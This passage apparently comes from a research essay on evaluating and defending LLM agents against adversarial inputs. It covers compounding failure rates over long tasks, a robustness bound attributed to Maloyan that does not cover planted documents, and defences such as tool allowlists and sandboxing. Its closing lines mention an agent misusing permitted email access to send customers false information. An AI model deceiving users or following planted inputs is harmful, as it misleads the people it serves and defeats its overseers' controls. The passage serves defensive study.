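What an agent does at one step also affects what it reads at the next, so an evaluator can't write down the whole perturbation set in advance. If each of 20 tool calls can return any of ten plausible results, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. Long tasks also give rare failures more chances to occur. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 200 steps is 18%. In practice the steps are rarely independent, as the routing changes in QUIVER show.

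Maloyan proves that, under what he calls localized attacks, the vulnerability of a fixed decision rule is at most 1 − R, where R is the expected probability that its decision survives small changes to the input. This bound covers an attacker only if R reflects the changes that the attacker would choose. For attacks that are not localized, Maloyan relies on an empirical model. A planted document is hard to describe as a small change, so agents often face perturbations that the proof does not cover.

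Limiting what an agent can do avoids part of this problem. If a payment system rejects every transfer the agent isn't authorised to make, even an unanticipated prompt, document or tool result can't get such a transfer through. The guarantee depends on the payment system working correctly, not on the model's robustness.

Maloyan's defences include a list of permitted tool calls for each session and an isolated environment for running code that the agent writes. Across 847 test scenarios, they lowered the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4%. But an agent can still misuse a permitted action. For example, an agent that is allowed to email customers can send them false information, and evaluators can estimate how often that happens only for the situations they test.
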